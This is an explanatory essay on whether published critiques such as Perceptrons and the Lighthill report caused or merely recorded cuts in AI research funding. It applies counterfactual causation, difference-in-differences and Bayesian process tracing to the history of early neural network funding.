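# Do Published Critiques Cause Shifts in AI Research Funding or Only Record Them?

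## What would it mean for a critique to cause a funding shift?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has lost money and favour several times, and histories of the field often name a published critique as the reason. The best-known example is *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The perceptron, proposed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1957, was a machine that learned to sort images by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. The book was a mathematical study of what such machines could and could not do. A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot, for example, learn the rule "one or the other but not both". The familiar story is that the book ended the funding of neural networks, the family of systems that includes the perceptron. The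 Nobel Committee for Physics repeats this story in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), writing that the book "led to a hiatus funding-wise".

Historians doubt that *Perceptrons* (1969) caused the shift away from neural networks, because money and researchers had begun to leave the field before the book came out. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Mikel Olazaran interviewed researchers and officials of the period and dated the field's crisis to about 1965.

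The same doubt can arise whenever a famous text and a funding cut occur close together in time. Here, a critique is a published argument that a research approach is failing or cannot succeed, so private doubts and single failed experiments do not count. A research approach is a shared way of attacking a problem, with its own methods and community. A funding shift is a lasting change in the amount or share of money that an approach receives. The share matters because when a field's budget grows, an approach can keep all its funding and still fall from half of the field's total to a tenth.

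### The rivals and their funders

From the 1950s to the 1980s the main rival of neural networks was symbolic AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of explicit symbols according to rules. Programmers write those rules themselves, whereas a neural network learns from examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, through a procedure that adjusts its connections whenever it gets one wrong. Symbolic AI had more prestige. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were AI specialists, and that all four favoured the symbolic approach. Minsky was one of them, so the most famous critic of neural networks was also a leader of the approach that competed with them for funding.

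Three public funders recur in this history. The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded Rosenblatt's perceptron. The US government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, in reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and later added "Defense" to its name, making it DARPA. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that in the 1960s his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 where ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands, or even millions. In Britain, the Science Research Council (SRC) funded academic science and commissioned the Lighthill report of 1973, a critical review of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill.

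A critic's influence on a funder depends on how the funder makes decisions. At ONR and ARPA, a single programme officer with a budget chose which people to back. According to Haigh, ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review and without holding them to specific deliverables. A critic who convinced that officer could shift a great deal of money. But officers also had their own theories about when to move on. Denicoff believed that any programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of its eventual progress within a few years, and that the money, which seldom grows, then goes to the next exciting field. An officer who follows this rule will take money from an ageing approach whether or not anyone has published a critique of it.

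On a peer panel, by contrast, several scientists score competing proposals, and the funder pays for the best until the money runs out. One reviewer persuaded by a critique cannot end funding for an approach, but slightly lower scores from two or three reviewers are enough to get a proposal near the cut-off rejected. Private donors have also funded AI since the beginning (the Rockefeller Foundation financed the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where the field took shape). A donor who answers to no panel can act on one persuasive essay within weeks or ignore every critic for years.

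An AI winter is a period in which, by common account, funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply across the field. An early printed use of the term is in McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*, the transcript of a conference panel held the year before. Drew McDermott of Yale University described a future worst case that he thought unlikely: government projects fail, start-ups collapse, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Writers now usually count two winters, one beginning in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s, though Haigh disputes the first. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) links three critiques, including *Perceptrons* and the Lighthill report, to the first winter. For the second, it names only the collapse of the market for expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human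 specialists) and the weak practical performance of the neural networks of the day. It names no critique for that winter, so a field can evidently lose its funding without a famous critique causing the loss.

### Cause and record

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's 1973 version of a standard philosophical test for causes. When two distinct events have both happened, the later one depends causally on the earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. A claim like this, about what would have happened if things had been different, is called a counterfactual.

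Most research approaches eventually lose their funding, so a test based only on whether the funding would have gone anyway would find that almost no critique caused a loss. Lewis (2000) discusses the same difficulty in *Causation as Influence*, using the outlaw Ned Kelly, who was hanged. Kelly would have died some day anyway, but the hanging still caused his death. Lewis's answer was to consider when and how an event happens as well as whether it does. Applied to funding, this means a critique causes a shift if, without it, the shift would not have happened, or would have been later, smaller or directed elsewhere. A critique records a shift if it describes a loss of confidence or funding that would have run the same course without it.

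A critique's effect on funding depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an approach's funding falls from $10 million a year to $4 million after a damaging critique. If poor results alone would have reduced it to $6 million, the critique accounts for $2 million of the annual fall and the results for the other $4 million. If the whole cut would have come three years later anyway, the critique cost the approach $18 million in total and had no effect on its funding after the third year. The critique might also leave the approach's losses unchanged but determine that the money goes to a rival approach rather than, for example, a road-building programme.

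To imagine the world without the critique, we remove only the text and keep everything else as it was up to the day of publication, including the bad results and the officials' private doubts. Lewis excluded backward reasoning from the test, so we cannot assume that without the critique the results must have been better and the funding would therefore have continued.

Few budget decisions are certain in advance, but the test can also be stated in terms of probability. Lewis counted one event as depending on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. So if a critique raises the chance of a cut from 10% to 60%, and the cut happens, the critique is a cause of it, even though the cut might have happened anyway.

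Lewis also saw that this test counts too many things as causes. A man who eats a large dinner before taking poison may die a little later than he would have on an empty stomach. The dinner affects the time of death, but nobody would call it a cause. Lewis replied that people may ignore negligible differences and compare the sizes of the rest. By the same reasoning, a critique that brought a funding cut forward by a week would not count as a cause of the cut.

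Backup causes are harder to deal with. In another of Lewis's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Two critics can be in the same position if they have similar reports ready and one publishes first. A historian assigning credit or blame would say the first critic caused the shift. Someone deciding whether a critique is worth writing will care more that the second report would have had nearly the same effect.

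### Five ways a critique and a cut can be related

A critique and a cut that appear close together may stand in any of the following relations. All the examples are invented.

| Relation | Example | Without the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A donor about to renew a grant reads an essay against the approach and gives the money to a rival. | The approach keeps its grant. |
| Hastening | An agency that plans to close a programme in 1995 reads a hostile report and closes it in 1992. | The same cut comes three years later. |
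| Justification | A director who has already decided to shut a laboratory quotes a new book in the closing letter. | The laboratory shuts on the same day. |
| Common cause | Robots keep failing their field tests. A professor writes a critique, and an official who never reads it cuts the budget. | The official makes the same cut. |
| Link invented by later memory | Grants end in 1980, a critique appears in 1983, and a textbook of 2000 gives the critique as the reason. | The grants have been gone for three years. |

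Hastening fits the definition of a cause, since the money would have moved later without the critique. It needs its own row because it changes when the money moves but not where it goes, and because people who say that a book "killed" an approach rarely mean only that the book made it end sooner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) illustrates a common cause with two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but almost always together. One would suspect a shared underground source before supposing that either geyser set off the other. In research funding, the common cause is most often disappointing results, which critics and officials can see at the same time.

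Links between critiques and funding shifts that were invented, or at least simplified, in retrospect are more common than one might expect, because the people who write a field's history tend to have taken part in it. Haigh observes that graduates of a few elite AI laboratories were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, and so to shape how the field is remembered. Olazaran's article in *Social Studies of Science* traces the official history of the dispute over neural networks to symbolic AI researchers' need to legitimise their approach, which was by then the established one. Researchers rewrote that history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version gave him a role in a romantic story with the resonances of a fairytale, though he had an obvious interest in saying so once neural networks were back in fashion.

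One critique can have several of these relations to funding at once. Suppose a translation system performs badly for years, which worries the agency funding it and prompts a linguist to publish an attack on it. The agency's director already wants to stop and quotes the attack to a reluctant board, which agrees a year earlier than it otherwise would have. A foundation abroad, with no previous doubts, reads the attack and cancels its own translation programme. A textbook later credits the linguist with ending both programmes. The attack shares a common cause with the agency's cut, and it also justified and hastened that cut. It caused the foundation's cut outright. Whether a critique "caused the collapse" therefore has to be assessed separately for each funder.

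A critique's role is easiest to misjudge when a funder uses it to justify a cut. If a director already wants to stop a programme and cites a critique to the board, the critique is a cause of the cut only if the board would have refused without it. It can therefore be a cause without changing the director's mind, so a funder's earlier doubts don't settle whether the critique caused the cut.

### The routes from a text to a budget

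The simplest route is persuasion, in which an official or a donor reads the critique, believes it and moves the money. Scholars of government call this instrumental use. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) lists it as one of three kinds of use in a typology by the policy scholar Carol Weiss. Most people mean this kind when they say that a critique ended an approach, but it may well be uncommon. Carrie Conaway, writing about a 1977 article by Weiss, highlights the finding that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

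A critique can also help a funder that already has doubts justify cuts. Cutting a programme makes enemies, and it is easier for an official who can point to an outside authority. This falls under Weiss's category of tactical use. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss found that agencies sometimes use research to deflect criticism, and sometimes ally themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. Research is also more likely to make a difference, according to the summary, when it "finds ready-made partisans who will fight for its implementation". A funder can go further and commission the critique itself. Haigh places the Lighthill report among these commissioned reviews.

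A third way a critique can shift funding is by changing what researchers choose to work on. Students read the critique and choose another subject, supervisors stop suggesting the topic, and within a few years the funder receives fewer proposals and spends less on the approach, without having formed any opinion of the argument. Minsky believed something like this happened with *Perceptrons*. In an interview that Olazaran quotes, he said that he and Papert had finished off all the easy conjectures and so left nothing for a beginner to do.

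The slowest way for a critique to shift funding is by changing the standard reviewers use to judge proposals. Suppose a critic argues that success on toy problems is no evidence of success on real ones. Ten years later, every panel asks applicants for a test under realistic conditions, and few reviewers remember where the demand came from. Weiss calls this conceptual use, meaning that research changes how people think about a problem before they decide anything. The effect on funding could be large but hard to find in an archive, because no single decision would mention the critique.

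Delay makes all four routes harder to trace. At the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander of DARPA said that government funding is hard to start but, once started, likely to continue for a while. A critique could therefore change an official's mind years before it changes the budget, and other events in between might explain the cut equally well.

Disappointment can also lead to funding cuts without any published critique. Roger Schank, another speaker on the panel, feared that large companies would set up AI groups with poorly trained staff and get little from them, and that the companies' presidents would then complain directly to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He thought the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" to the field's prospects. If most cuts happen this way, a critique published in the same year as a cut will seem to have had more influence than it did.

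### Who needs to know

If critiques only record what funders have already concluded, it matters little whether a critic overstates the case or makes it well. If critiques cause funding shifts, a mistaken one can take years of work away from an approach that would have succeeded, as neural networks eventually did.

Researchers whose work is criticized have to choose between spending their time on a rebuttal and spending it on improving their results. A rebuttal makes sense if the critique is changing minds. But if poor results led to both the critique and the funding cut, a rebuttal won't restore the funding, and only better results are likely to.

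Funders may also count the same evidence twice. An official who has seen an approach disappoint, and then reads a critique based on the same disappointments, has learned less than it seems. This matters most where a handful of funders supply most of the money. Haigh argues that early AI was so exposed to changes of mind in government because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and lacked commercial products. If one funder misreads a critique, an approach with fifty independent funders can survive, but one with only two or three may not. Some approaches in AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have that few.

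## How can a cause be told from a record after the event?

A historian cannot observe how AI funding in the 1970s would have gone without the Lighthill report. To judge what a critique changed, the historian has to infer what the funder would otherwise have done from budgets, dated papers and the memories of people who were there. Four tests help, though all have weak points. The historian can check whether the money fell before the critique appeared (timing), whether similar programmes that nobody had criticised also lost money (comparison), whether the funder's own papers cite the critique (documents), and whether the money moved as the critic recommended (fit).

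### Timing

A cause cannot come after its effect, so an argument did not cause a funding cut if the funder made the cut before anyone there could have encountered the argument. A cut that follows a critique may still have another cause, so this test is mainly useful for ruling causes out.

Choosing the dates is difficult because the publication date is often too late. Scientists circulate drafts, give talks and speak to officials, so a funder may act on an argument a year or two before it is in print. Economists meet the same problem when people respond to a law before it takes effect. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, deal with it by treating the decision to adopt a policy and its implementation as two separate causes. They cite evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums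 before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The insurers could respond to the application the state had already filed. A critique's equivalent of that application is the first draft or lecture that reached the funder.

Ignoring responses that come before an event can hide much of its effect. When the economists Malani and Reif studied how limits on lawsuits affect the supply of doctors, allowing for anticipation doubled their estimate. But anticipation can also be used to defend almost any causal claim, since a defender can always say that the funder must have heard the argument before it was published. A funding shift that came before publication should therefore count as an effect only if there is evidence that the argument had already reached the funder, such as a dated draft with a distribution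 list.

The date of the cut also needs care, because spending can fall well after the decision to reduce it. If an official decides in 1982 not to renew a grant that runs until 1984, spending will fall after a critique published in 1983, even though the decision came first.

Comparing average funding before and after a critique can also mislead. If a programme receives $10 million and then $8 million in the two years before a critique, and $6 million and then $4 million in the two years after it, its average annual funding falls from $9 million to $5 million. But its funding fell by $2 million every year, and extending the trend from the first two years would have predicted the last two exactly.

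The standard way to allow for such a trend is an interrupted time series, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*. The trend from before the event, continued unchanged, stands in for the world without it. In its basic form the model is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Here Y is the funding, T is the number of years since the series began, and X is 0 before the critique and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is any sudden change in level, and β₃ is any change in slope. For the invented programme, β₀ is 10, β₁ is −2, and β₂ and β₃ are both 0.

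This result assumes that the decline would have continued. If funding would instead have levelled off at $8 million, the critique cost the programme $2 million in the first year and $4 million in the second. Two early figures are too few to tell which would have happened, because a straight line runs through any two points. In their example of the Italian ban on smoking in public places, Lopez Bernal and colleagues had 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, which showed a drop of about 11% after the ban. Historians of AI funding usually have only a few annual totals, some of them estimates.

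Splitting a funding series at the date of the critique also makes it easier to find a break there. *Segmented Linear Regression Models for Assessing Change in Retrospective Studies in Healthcare* warns that the method can credit an event with a change that happened well before it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what kind of change they expect and how long after the event they expect it. A historian who chooses the delay after seeing the budget will generally find one that fits.

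### Comparison

A recession or a change of government may occur in the same year as a critique, and the funding record of a single programme cannot separate their effects. The remedy is to compare that programme with one exposed to the same events but not to the critique.

The usual calculation is a difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Let a criticised programme fall from $10 million to $5 million while a comparison programme falls from $10 million to $8 million. The first lost $5 million and the second $2 million, so the estimate is

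(5 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −3

On this reckoning $2 million would have gone anyway, and the critique cost the programme $3 million a year.

The estimate is right only if both programmes would have changed by the same amount without the critique. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The two programmes can start at different levels. Nobody can observe how the criticised programme would have changed without the critique.

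One reason to doubt the assumption here is that critics do not choose their targets at random. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that, when little is known about how selection works, the assumption holds only if whatever drives selection carries no information about how the outcome would have changed anyway. One of its examples is a job training scheme that people enter when their earnings drop below some threshold. If a bad year explains the low earnings, they would probably have recovered without training, and the scheme gets credit for the recovery. With critiques the error is likely to run the other way, because a programme in trouble attracts critics and may well keep declining. If the failed demonstrations that drew the critic's attention would by themselves have taken the programme's funding to $6 million, the true effect of the critique is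 −1, not −3.

Researchers often check that the two groups moved together beforehand, but this provides limited reassurance. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* points out that parallel earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold, and according to *When Should Pre-trends Be Parallel?* such checks cannot replace an argument about how the selection came about. Funding for two laboratories can move together for ten years until one fails an important trial, and that failure can then cause both the critique and the funding cut.

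The critique must also not affect the comparison programme, which is hard to ensure when both programmes draw on the same budget. Suppose the critique moved $1 million from the criticised programme to the comparison programme, which ended with $8 million. Without the critique, the comparison programme would have fallen by $3 million to $7 million, so the true effect on the criticised programme is −$2 million, and the comparison overstates the damage. The opposite error occurs if the critique frightens the funders of both programmes. The comparison programme's funding then falls too, and part of the damage looks like a general decline.

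The choice of units also matters because, as Baker and colleagues explain, trends that are parallel in one measure need not be parallel in another. Suppose the comparison programme is larger and falls from $40 million to $32 million, while the criticised programme falls from $10 million to $5 million. In dollars, the comparison programme lost $8 million and the criticised one lost $5 million, so the critique appears to have saved its target $3 million. In percentages, the comparison programme lost 20%. At that rate the criticised programme would have fallen to $8 million, so the estimated effect is again a loss of $3 million. Percentages are usually more sensible for programmes of very different size, though an approach's share of all funding is a third measure and can give another answer.

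### Documents

Funders leave minutes, memos, budget requests and rejection letters. A citation of a critique in one of these documents proves that somebody at the agency knew of it. Whether the citation is also evidence of influence depends on the document's date and audience. A memo to a superior, written while renewal was still undecided, is good evidence, while a press statement issued a month after the cut is much weaker, since by then the agency needed reasons it could defend in public.

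In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) examined how much citations reveal about the influence of research in 86 documents on childhood obesity from government agencies in New South Wales, Australia. The documents cited 263 peer-reviewed publications on obesity, mostly to support an argument or a choice of solution. Newson and colleagues could not always tell whether the cited work had influenced anything. They also found research that officials had considered but not cited, so a missing citation does not show that a critique had no effect. More than a quarter of the documents were not public, and the search did not cover cabinet briefings or internal minutes, where officials would probably be frankest. A critic can also persuade an official in conversation, leaving no written record.

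The most useful evidence would be two drafts of the same budget, one written before the official read the critique and one written after. If the figures match and only the stated reasons differ, the critique did not change the official's mind, though the board's papers may show that it persuaded the board.

### Fit

Almost every critique of a programme implies that it should get less money, so a cut matches the critic's advice whatever caused it. A match is better evidence that the critique had an effect when the advice was unusual, especially when the critic recommended more money for something, because an official looking for savings has no motive of their own to increase spending.

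Suppose a report advises an agency to close its robot project and double its spending on basic vision research. If the agency does both, the report probably shaped the budget. If it instead closes the robot project and cuts vision research too, it was more likely looking for savings and followed only the advice that suited it.

A funding decision can match a critique's advice because the funder and the critic already shared an opinion. For example, an agency may commission a review from someone whose views it knows, and so receive the advice it already wanted. A critique can also cause a decision that doesn't match its advice. An official may read only a newspaper account of a report and shut down work that the report defended. In that case, the work would have kept its funding if the report had not been published.

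### Weighing the evidence

The results of these tests often conflict, so a historian has to combine them. Political scientists who explain single events call their method process tracing. They follow the steps that led to the event and look for evidence they would expect if one explanation were true but not if its rivals were. In a scheme associated with Stephen Van Evera, two kinds of evidence are especially useful.

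A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If a critique persuaded an official to make a cut, that official must have known the argument beforehand. The claim fails if the official didn't know it, but gains little support if the official did, because officials know many arguments that they ignore. A smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation that passes it, but does little to weaken one that fails. A letter in which an official withdraws a renewal already drafted, and gives the critique as the reason, would be strong evidence that the critique caused the cut. Few archives contain such a letter, so its absence is only weak evidence against the claim.

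Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider these categories unnecessary, since evidence can have any degree of strength. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In the form that compares two explanations, it reads

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if cause ÷ probability of the evidence if record)

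One can estimate each probability by assuming the explanation is true and considering how surprising the evidence would then be. The starting odds can be even if there is no good reason to favour either explanation. The figures below are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if cause | Probability if record | Odds of cause to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1:1 |
| Money began to leave before publication | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1:4 |
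| A memo from the funder cites the critique | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3:4 |

The early loss of money is four times as likely if the critique only recorded the shift as it is if the critique helped cause it. It could still happen if the critique was a cause, because a critique can deepen a decline that has already begun. The memo is three times as likely if the critique was a cause. Starting from even odds, the two items nearly cancel out, leaving odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%, that the critique was a cause.

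The figure of 0.2 for the memo rests on the assumption that an official who didn't need the critique would seldom mention it, which may be wrong. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less so if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, the memo is strong evidence that the official didn't ignore the critique, but weak evidence that he didn't want a pretext. If he wrote it to justify a decision he had already made, the probability that he would cite the critique might be 0.6 even though it changed nothing. The memo is then equally likely under both explanations, so the odds stay at 1:4, or 20%.

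Multiplying the two ratios also assumed that the early loss of money had no bearing on the memo. Fairfield and Charman insist that the probability of each new item must take the earlier ones as known. An agency that has already begun to withdraw money has a cut to defend, so the early loss makes a memo citing the critique more likely if the critique was only a record. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the probability of the memo if the critique was a cause stays at 0.6, the final odds are 3:10, or about 23%.

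Counting one item twice causes a larger error. Suppose the agency's annual report repeats the memo's sentence about the critique. Once the memo is known, the repeated sentence is about equally likely under both explanations, so it should leave the odds that the critique was a cause at 3:4, a probability of 43%. A historian who treats it as fresh evidence, again three times as likely if the critique was a cause, would wrongly raise the odds to 9:4, a probability of 69%.

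Fairfield and Charman concede that such numbers are partly arbitrary. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at about 30 decibels on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, whereas the memo's ratio is 3 to 1. A reader who began 80% sure that the critique was a cause would still be 75% sure after both items in the table. The arithmetic is more useful for showing where people disagree. Two historians who disagree about whether a book ended a programme may find that they differ only on how likely officials are to cite books that did not influence them.

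### Why famous cases mislead

Historians tend to write about critiques that were followed by cuts, because a programme that carries on as before gives them no crisis to explain. This selection can make critiques look influential when they were not. If funders cut one programme in five over some period, whether or not anyone has criticised it, then of 100 criticised programmes, 20 will lose money and 80 will not. Readers of histories that mention only the 20 will see a cut after every critique, although the critiques had no effect.

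To avoid the error, one has to collect critiques regardless of what happened next, and compare how often cuts followed them with how often programmes that nobody criticised were cut. The forgotten critiques, which no cut followed, may be the large majority. According to AcaWiki's summary, Carol Weiss judged that most studies commissioned to guide policy have no discernible effect on it, and that the few with a direct effect usually influence low-level decisions. Weiss was writing about social research, so the judgement applies only loosely to attacks on a research approach, but it suggests that even odds may be too generous for a critique picked at random. In a famous case, the later cut alone should count for very little as evidence, since the case would probably not be famous without it.

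A related problem with interviews is that participants tend to overrate the influence of texts, often sincerely. A book is easier to remember and build a story around than a loss of confidence spread over five years of meetings, because it has an author, a title and a date. Researchers also read the attacks on their own field but were seldom present when officials set the budget. Some participants have a motive to exaggerate a critique's influence. A researcher may find it more comfortable to blame a lost grant on a hostile critic than on poor results, and the critic may enjoy the credit.

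For Fairfield and Charman, the evidence is that a particular person made a statement, and they ask how likely that person would be to make it under each explanation. If a researcher who lost a grant would blame a critique with a probability of 0.8 when it was the cause and 0.6 when it was not, the remark moves even odds only to 4:3, or 57%. Five colleagues who tell the same story add little if they all learned it from the same history of the field. Testimony against the speaker's interest is worth more, such as a critic's admission that the funder had decided before the critique was written.

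## Did the book Perceptrons end funding for neural networks?

Popular accounts from The Open University and The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, still link the loss of perceptron funding to the book. Most of the evidence for checking this comes from interviews that Olazaran held in autumn 1989, twenty years after the book was published. Neural networks had just become popular again, so the people who had built, criticized or declined to fund them all had reputations to protect.

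### The machine and its learning rule

A perceptron contains three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a grid called the retina, and each detects whether light falls on one point. Each association unit receives signals from some of the sensory units and fires if their total reaches a threshold. A response unit multiplies each association unit's signal by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches its own threshold and 0 otherwise. The Mark 1, a room-sized machine that Rosenblatt's team built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had 400 sensory units, 512 association units and eight response units. Motors turned the dials that stored its weights.

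Only the weights leading into the response units change. After each picture a trainer compares the machine's answer with the right one and adjusts every weight by this rule:

change in weight = η × (right answer − machine's answer) × input

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of each correction, and the input is 1 if the association unit fired and 0 if it did not. When the response unit's output is correct, the bracket is zero and the weights don't change. If the unit should have fired but did not, the weights on its active inputs go up, and if it fired when it should not have, they go down.

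Suppose a response unit with two inputs has to learn "and", so it should fire only when both inputs are on. Both weights start at 0, the threshold is fixed at 1.5, and the learning rate η is 0.5. The first time both inputs are on, the sum is 0 and the unit fails to fire, so both weights rise to 0.5. The next time, the sum is 1, which is still too low, so both weights rise to 1. After these two corrections, the unit has learned "and", because both inputs together give a sum of 2, which is above the threshold, and one input alone gives only 1.

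Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that this procedure always succeeds in a finite number of steps if some set of weights solves the task. Minsky later said that he had not believed the claim at first and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem does not show which tasks have a solution.

The public had heard larger promises in 1958, when the New York Times reported after a press conference in Washington that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its own existence. In the experiment behind the report, a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer had to identify whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. It had not learned what a square was, because perceptrons grouped pictures by how many points of the retina they shared. They would group a square with a triangle in the same place rather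 than with a square that didn't overlap it. Rosenblatt admitted this in print the same year.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known limitation concerns "exclusive or", the rule "one or the other but not both". Call the two weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. To follow the rule, a response unit connected directly to the two inputs would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs that are on | Right answer | Condition |
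|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 < θ |
| First only | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| Second only | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| Both | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so the fourth condition fails. Therefore no weights can solve the task, whichever learning rule is used.

Adding one unit solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then sends a signal of −2 to the response unit. If the other weights are 1 and the response unit's threshold is 0.5, either input alone gives a sum of 1, so the response unit fires. Both inputs together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire. Engineers now call such an intermediate unit a hidden unit.

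Specialists knew all this well before 1969. In a review published in 1961, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, and warned that the share of logical functions they can compute shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. They can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, or less than 3%. Hawkins also knew that more layers would help, and that nobody had a general method for training them.

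Minsky and Papert's results went beyond exclusive-or, which a complete perceptron can compute if one association unit receives both inputs and serves as the hidden unit. They therefore asked how much of the retina an association unit needs to receive input from. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of points connected to any one of its association units. They reasoned that a machine that combines many small pieces of local evidence is interesting only if its order stays low. Otherwise, at least one unit needs input from most of the picture, and the parallel design has no advantage.

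Minsky and Papert's worst case was parity, or whether the number of lit points is odd or even. On a retina of two points, this is exclusive-or. They proved that on a retina of N points, the order, meaning the largest number of points any one association unit must see, is N. Parity does not depend on which points are lit, so one can average the machine's weights over every rearrangement of the retina without changing its answers. After averaging, the response unit's sum is a polynomial in n, the number of lit points, and its degree is no higher than the order. As n runs from 0 to N, the right answer flips at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold N times, which requires a degree of at least N. To compute parity on the Mark 1's retina, at least one association unit would have had to see all 400 points, but none saw more than 40.

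The other famous case is connectedness, meaning whether the lit points form a single piece. The order needed to compute it grows without limit as the retina gets larger. The proof is easiest to follow for a machine whose association units each cover only a small disc. Take a figure in two pieces that is too long for any unit to cover both ends. Suppose that changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. For the machine to classify the original figure and both singly changed figures correctly, its sum must rise with each change. Making both changes raises the sum by both amounts, so the machine wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

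An ordinary serial program can easily tell whether a figure is connected. It starts from one lit point, spreads to lit neighbours until it finds no more, erases what it has found and checks whether any lit points are left. Olazaran regards this as one of the critics' strongest arguments, because it compared the perceptron with the digital computer, the tool of the rival approach.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several adjustable layers. In a short passage near the end of the book, they wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to such networks. They gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but called it an important research problem to settle whether that judgement was right. Today's AI systems are networks with many adjustable layers, so the judgement was wrong, but in 1969 nobody could train such a network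 well enough to show this.

### Who had already left

Three American projects dominated the early field, and two of them had ended before the book came out.

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) took up neural networks after Rosenblatt visited around 1959 to look for engineers who could make smaller weights. Its machine, Minos, had 6,600 weights, more than any other machine of the period. The US Army paid for most of the work under two contracts, the second of which ended in January 1966. Perceptrons was published in 1969, so it cannot explain why that contract ended. Progress had been slow. In one test, the researchers trained Minos on 75 pictures of map symbols, and after 75 rounds it still got about five of them wrong. Charles Rosen, who had secured the Army's money, told Olazaran that funds were running out and that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group turned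 to Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs, which ARPA supported for six or seven years.

In 1960, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University developed its own learning rule, in which the size of each correction depends on the size of the error. The rule worked for networks with one adjustable layer, but Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" with two. The same rule worked well in antennas that could learn to ignore a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories were applying related methods to telephone lines. Widrow pursued these applications because they were succeeding. The group also changed the meaning of "adaline", its name for its basic device, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element".

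Widrow dated his group's move to signal processing to about 1965 or 1966, when he said his collaborator Marcian Hoff left Stanford to join Intel, but Intel did not exist until 1968. The group's paper on adaptive antennas came out in 1967, so the move did begin before the book. But Widrow was recalling these events two decades later, and SRI's contract dates are better evidence because they come from reports written at the time.

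Rosenblatt never gave up perceptrons, so the popular story depends mainly on what happened to his funding. ONR was his main and perhaps only funder, but its small grants could not cover the far larger machines he wanted to build. ARPA, which Haigh describes as the biggest funder of computing projects in the 1960s, could have afforded them. Denicoff, the ONR official, was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" *Perceptrons*, and said this was because he offered no large practical benefit.

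Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. He also remembered that Rosenblatt had taken part in some kind of peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. ONR worked with him anyway, but the lack of a clearance is unlikely to have helped him elsewhere in the Defense Department.

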